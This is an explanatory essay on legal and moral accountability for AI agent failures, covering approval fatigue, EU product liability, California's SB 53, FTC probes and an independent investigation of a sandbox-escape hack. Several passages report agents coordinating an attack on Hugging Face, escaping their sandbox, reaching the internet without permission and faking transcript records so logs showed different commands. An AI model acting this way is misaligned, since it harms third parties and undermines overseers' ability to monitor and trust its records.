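A developer that can't predict a particular mistake may still know how often mistakes will happen. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 people, auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands. If it lets through a disastrous deletion tomorrow, Anthropic will not have foreseen that deletion, but it can answer for its decision to accept the risk, because it knew that some dangerous commands would get through. It is harder to hold a company responsible for failures that nobody has measured, which gives companies a reason not to measure them unless the law treats the failure to test as a fault in itself.

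Responsibility can also disappear because too many parties share it, which *Regulating AI Agents* calls the "many hands" problem. One company may train a model, a second build an agent from it and a third deploy the agent, and each knows things the others don't. According to the article, requiring the first company to disclose information to the others doesn't solve the problem.

A legislature can close part of the gap by separating compensation from blame. Under strict liability, a company pays for the damage its product causes even if it was careful, so the victim is compensated even if nobody deserves punishment.

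### The person who approved the 200th request

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and its makers, even though the operator typically had little control over what happened. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

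A 2018 crash in Arizona shows how this can work in court. A self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that the software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's emergency braking while the software was driving. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The NTSB put the driver's inattention first among the causes, but also criticised Uber for failing to supervise its drivers or guard against their complacency. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

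Suppose a programmer approves an agent's 200th request of the day, and the command wipes a customer database. The programmer understands the charge and can lose their job, so they meet the first two conditions for answering. It is less clear that they had a real choice. The software had a "no" button, but in Anthropic's test, people approved about 95% of the dangerous commands once they had seen 50 or more requests. If 19 people in 20 would have done the same, the fault lies more with the arrangement than with the programmer.

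Nobody would be responsible under Matthias's argument, because the developer could not have predicted that command and the programmer could not realistically have examined all 200. Elish's argument implies that the programmer will take the blame anyway, because the log records their approval and a manager who finds their name there can easily stop looking for other causes.

A fairer inquiry would examine who decided that one person should approve 200 requests, and what they knew about the results. Anthropic's figures have been public since August 2026, so an employer who relies on such approvals can hardly claim the failure surprised them. The programmer could still deserve some blame, for example if they ignored a clear warning that the database was live, or if the command was only their third request of the day.

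### What European product law will cover

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes companies strictly liable for defective software, including AI systems. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after sale. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, which is important when only the company holds the agent's transcripts. It can also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

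One missed command would not by itself prove that an AI reviewer is defective, because no overseer catches everything. A court would have to decide whether a reviewer that misses one dangerous command in nine is as safe as users are entitled to expect. The company could argue that people who approve commands by hand miss far more dangerous ones.

The directive also leaves out much of the damage that agents do. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or the loss of property or data. It excludes property used solely for work and data used for professional purposes. Neither a software team that lost its shared branches nor a company in Hugging Face's position could therefore claim under it. They would have to rely on a contract or prove carelessness under national law. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make carelessness easier to prove in cases involving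 AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

A person with a valid claim may still receive less compensation if their own fault contributed to the damage. A company could argue that a user who approved the command was at fault, so being treated as the moral crumple zone could also reduce the user's compensation.

### Laws that require a report

Nobody can hold a company accountable for an incident they don't know about. In the United States, which has no comprehensive federal AI law, some states have started to require reports. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to the text published by CounselStack, a legal database. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New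 York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027, with a general reporting deadline of 72 hours.

The Hugging Face hack was the first large test of California's law, and the law did not apply. A state official testified in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons. The law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

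The exclusion is arguably narrower than that. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, unless it does so in a test designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so a strict official might have refused to apply the exclusion. But the state would also have had to find that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

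The public might not have learned anything from a report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies. Officials can still hold a company to account in private, since the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but outsiders can't check whether they are doing so. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

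Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier, stricter bill would have covered the hack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener had an interest in this claim, as he was running for Congress partly on AI safety when he made it. But OpenAI, which opposed both bills, has since moved towards his position, asking California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack (Constantin, 2026). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026), and in November the state released its next steps towards mandatory standards.

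The federal government has mostly relied on warnings. In October 2026 it emerged that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications to the government during a test. President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling all AI companies to report such incidents immediately and correct them. Its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. It builds on an accord with AI executives that Trump has called "morally binding", so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report an incident.

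### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has stronger powers. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the FTC demanded documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and told Axios that individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands.

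This comes close to Bovens's definition of accountability, because the companies have to explain themselves to a body that can take them to court. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic has warned the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

But the agency's powers do not fit oversight failures very well. It can act against practices unfair or deceptive to consumers. A company that exaggerated how much its AI reviewer catches might have deceived consumers. One that published an accurate miss rate, as Anthropic did, would be much harder to accuse of deception, even if the rate was high. An unfairness case requires substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. A company could argue that a user who clicked "approve" could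 have avoided the harm. And the main victim of the July hack was another company, which was not acting as OpenAI's customer.

The FTC's independence is also in question. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so he helps set the president's AI policy while investigating the companies it affects. Anthropic told investors that it expected disproportionate scrutiny from the government. A company preparing to sell shares has to disclose such risks, so the warning doesn't prove bias. But a human-only overseer may have interests of its own, and it needs courts or a legislature to hold it accountable.

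### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

Outside OpenAI, the most detailed public account of the hack came from the three investigators from METR and Redwood Research. No law required OpenAI to give them access. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used free computing credits from OpenAI.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July 2026. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely followed a list METR had already published. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except the general terms of the engagement. It also suggested changes to the report's emphasis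 and tone, and the investigators accepted some of them.

Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, called this inadequate in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive. Casar (2026) said "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access were no substitute for releasing the logs. The dates did not cover the agents' use of message boards since May or the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Casar also asked how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, and whether staff had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests.

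Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode AI praised the investigators' work but told Mission Local that it "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". Other critics say that investigators who depend on a company's goodwill for access to the next incident can't be fully independent.

The investigators think the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". They saw unredacted transcripts while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, and OpenAI let them return for more when the first set proved incomplete. As an unusual safeguard against silent censorship, they state at the start of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One passage they mark as redacted concerned how the main model was trained and used.

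The investigators' case is strong as far as the agents are concerned. They established that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and 700 had joined the attack, and the public would otherwise have had only the word of the companies involved. But they were studying AI systems, which can't be held accountable as OpenAI can. The investigation produced little accountability because it excluded the questions OpenAI's managers would have had to answer, such as why tests continued after a security alert on 27 June.

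Members of Congress have asked some of the missing questions. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI when it learned that its agents might have used other websites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this. But an individual member can't compel an answer, and Representative Casar had already complained that OpenAI hadn't answered many of his questions.

### Proposals for compulsory investigation

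METR had called for a more systematic approach soon after the hack became public (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). It proposed that companies log every incident in which an agent clearly defied its developers' or users' intentions, and that independent researchers lead or review deep investigations of the worst ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had already documented 44 cases of deliberate misconduct by agents at four companies.

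An investigation of this kind would look for the cause of the misconduct as well as describing it. For example, researchers might search a model's training data for earlier occasions when training had rewarded similar behaviour. They might also train a version without part of the data and see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. Its staff had only part of the access it wants when they went to OpenAI:

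| Access METR wants | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 from most of the agents involved, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data | None, as the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |

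METR proposes that companies cooperate voluntarily. Some critics of OpenAI's terms want the law to require cooperation once an incident passes a set level of severity, as it does in aviation. In the United States, the NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident. It chooses its own questions, can demand records and testimony, and decides what to publish. Airlines and manufacturers contribute technical knowledge but don't write the conclusions.

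The NTSB can't punish anyone, and its report is not admissible as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This encourages witnesses to be frank, and leaves regulators and courts to impose consequences using evidence they gather themselves. For AI, a similar investigator could explain a failure while the FTC or a state attorney general pursued the company separately. The Uber case shows that such an investigator can draw attention to a company's part in an accident, but prosecutors may still charge only the operator.

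A plane crash is hard to hide, but a company may be the only one to know that its agents have escaped. Compulsory investigations would therefore need a reporting law with a lower threshold than California's. Aircraft also carry protected flight recorders, whereas during the hack, agents worked out how to make the record show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts investigators examined contained such fakes. The fakes they found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. A law modelled on aviation would have to require records that agents can't alter.

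### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Investigators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. By 1 October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It told CBS News that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that its inquiry had found a pattern of misconduct (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

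The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job, and gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's reply that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

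OpenAI has not published the evidence from its inquiry, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone for leaking secrets, even to an evaluator it invited in. But the researchers fear that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has already discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. That effect could occur whichever account is true.

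California's protections for whistleblowers may not help in such cases. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. As passed, the law protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or particular people inside the company, but not to a private evaluator such as METR. A law on compulsory investigations could add official investigators to these recipients and specify what employees may tell them, so that staff would know which answers might get them fired.
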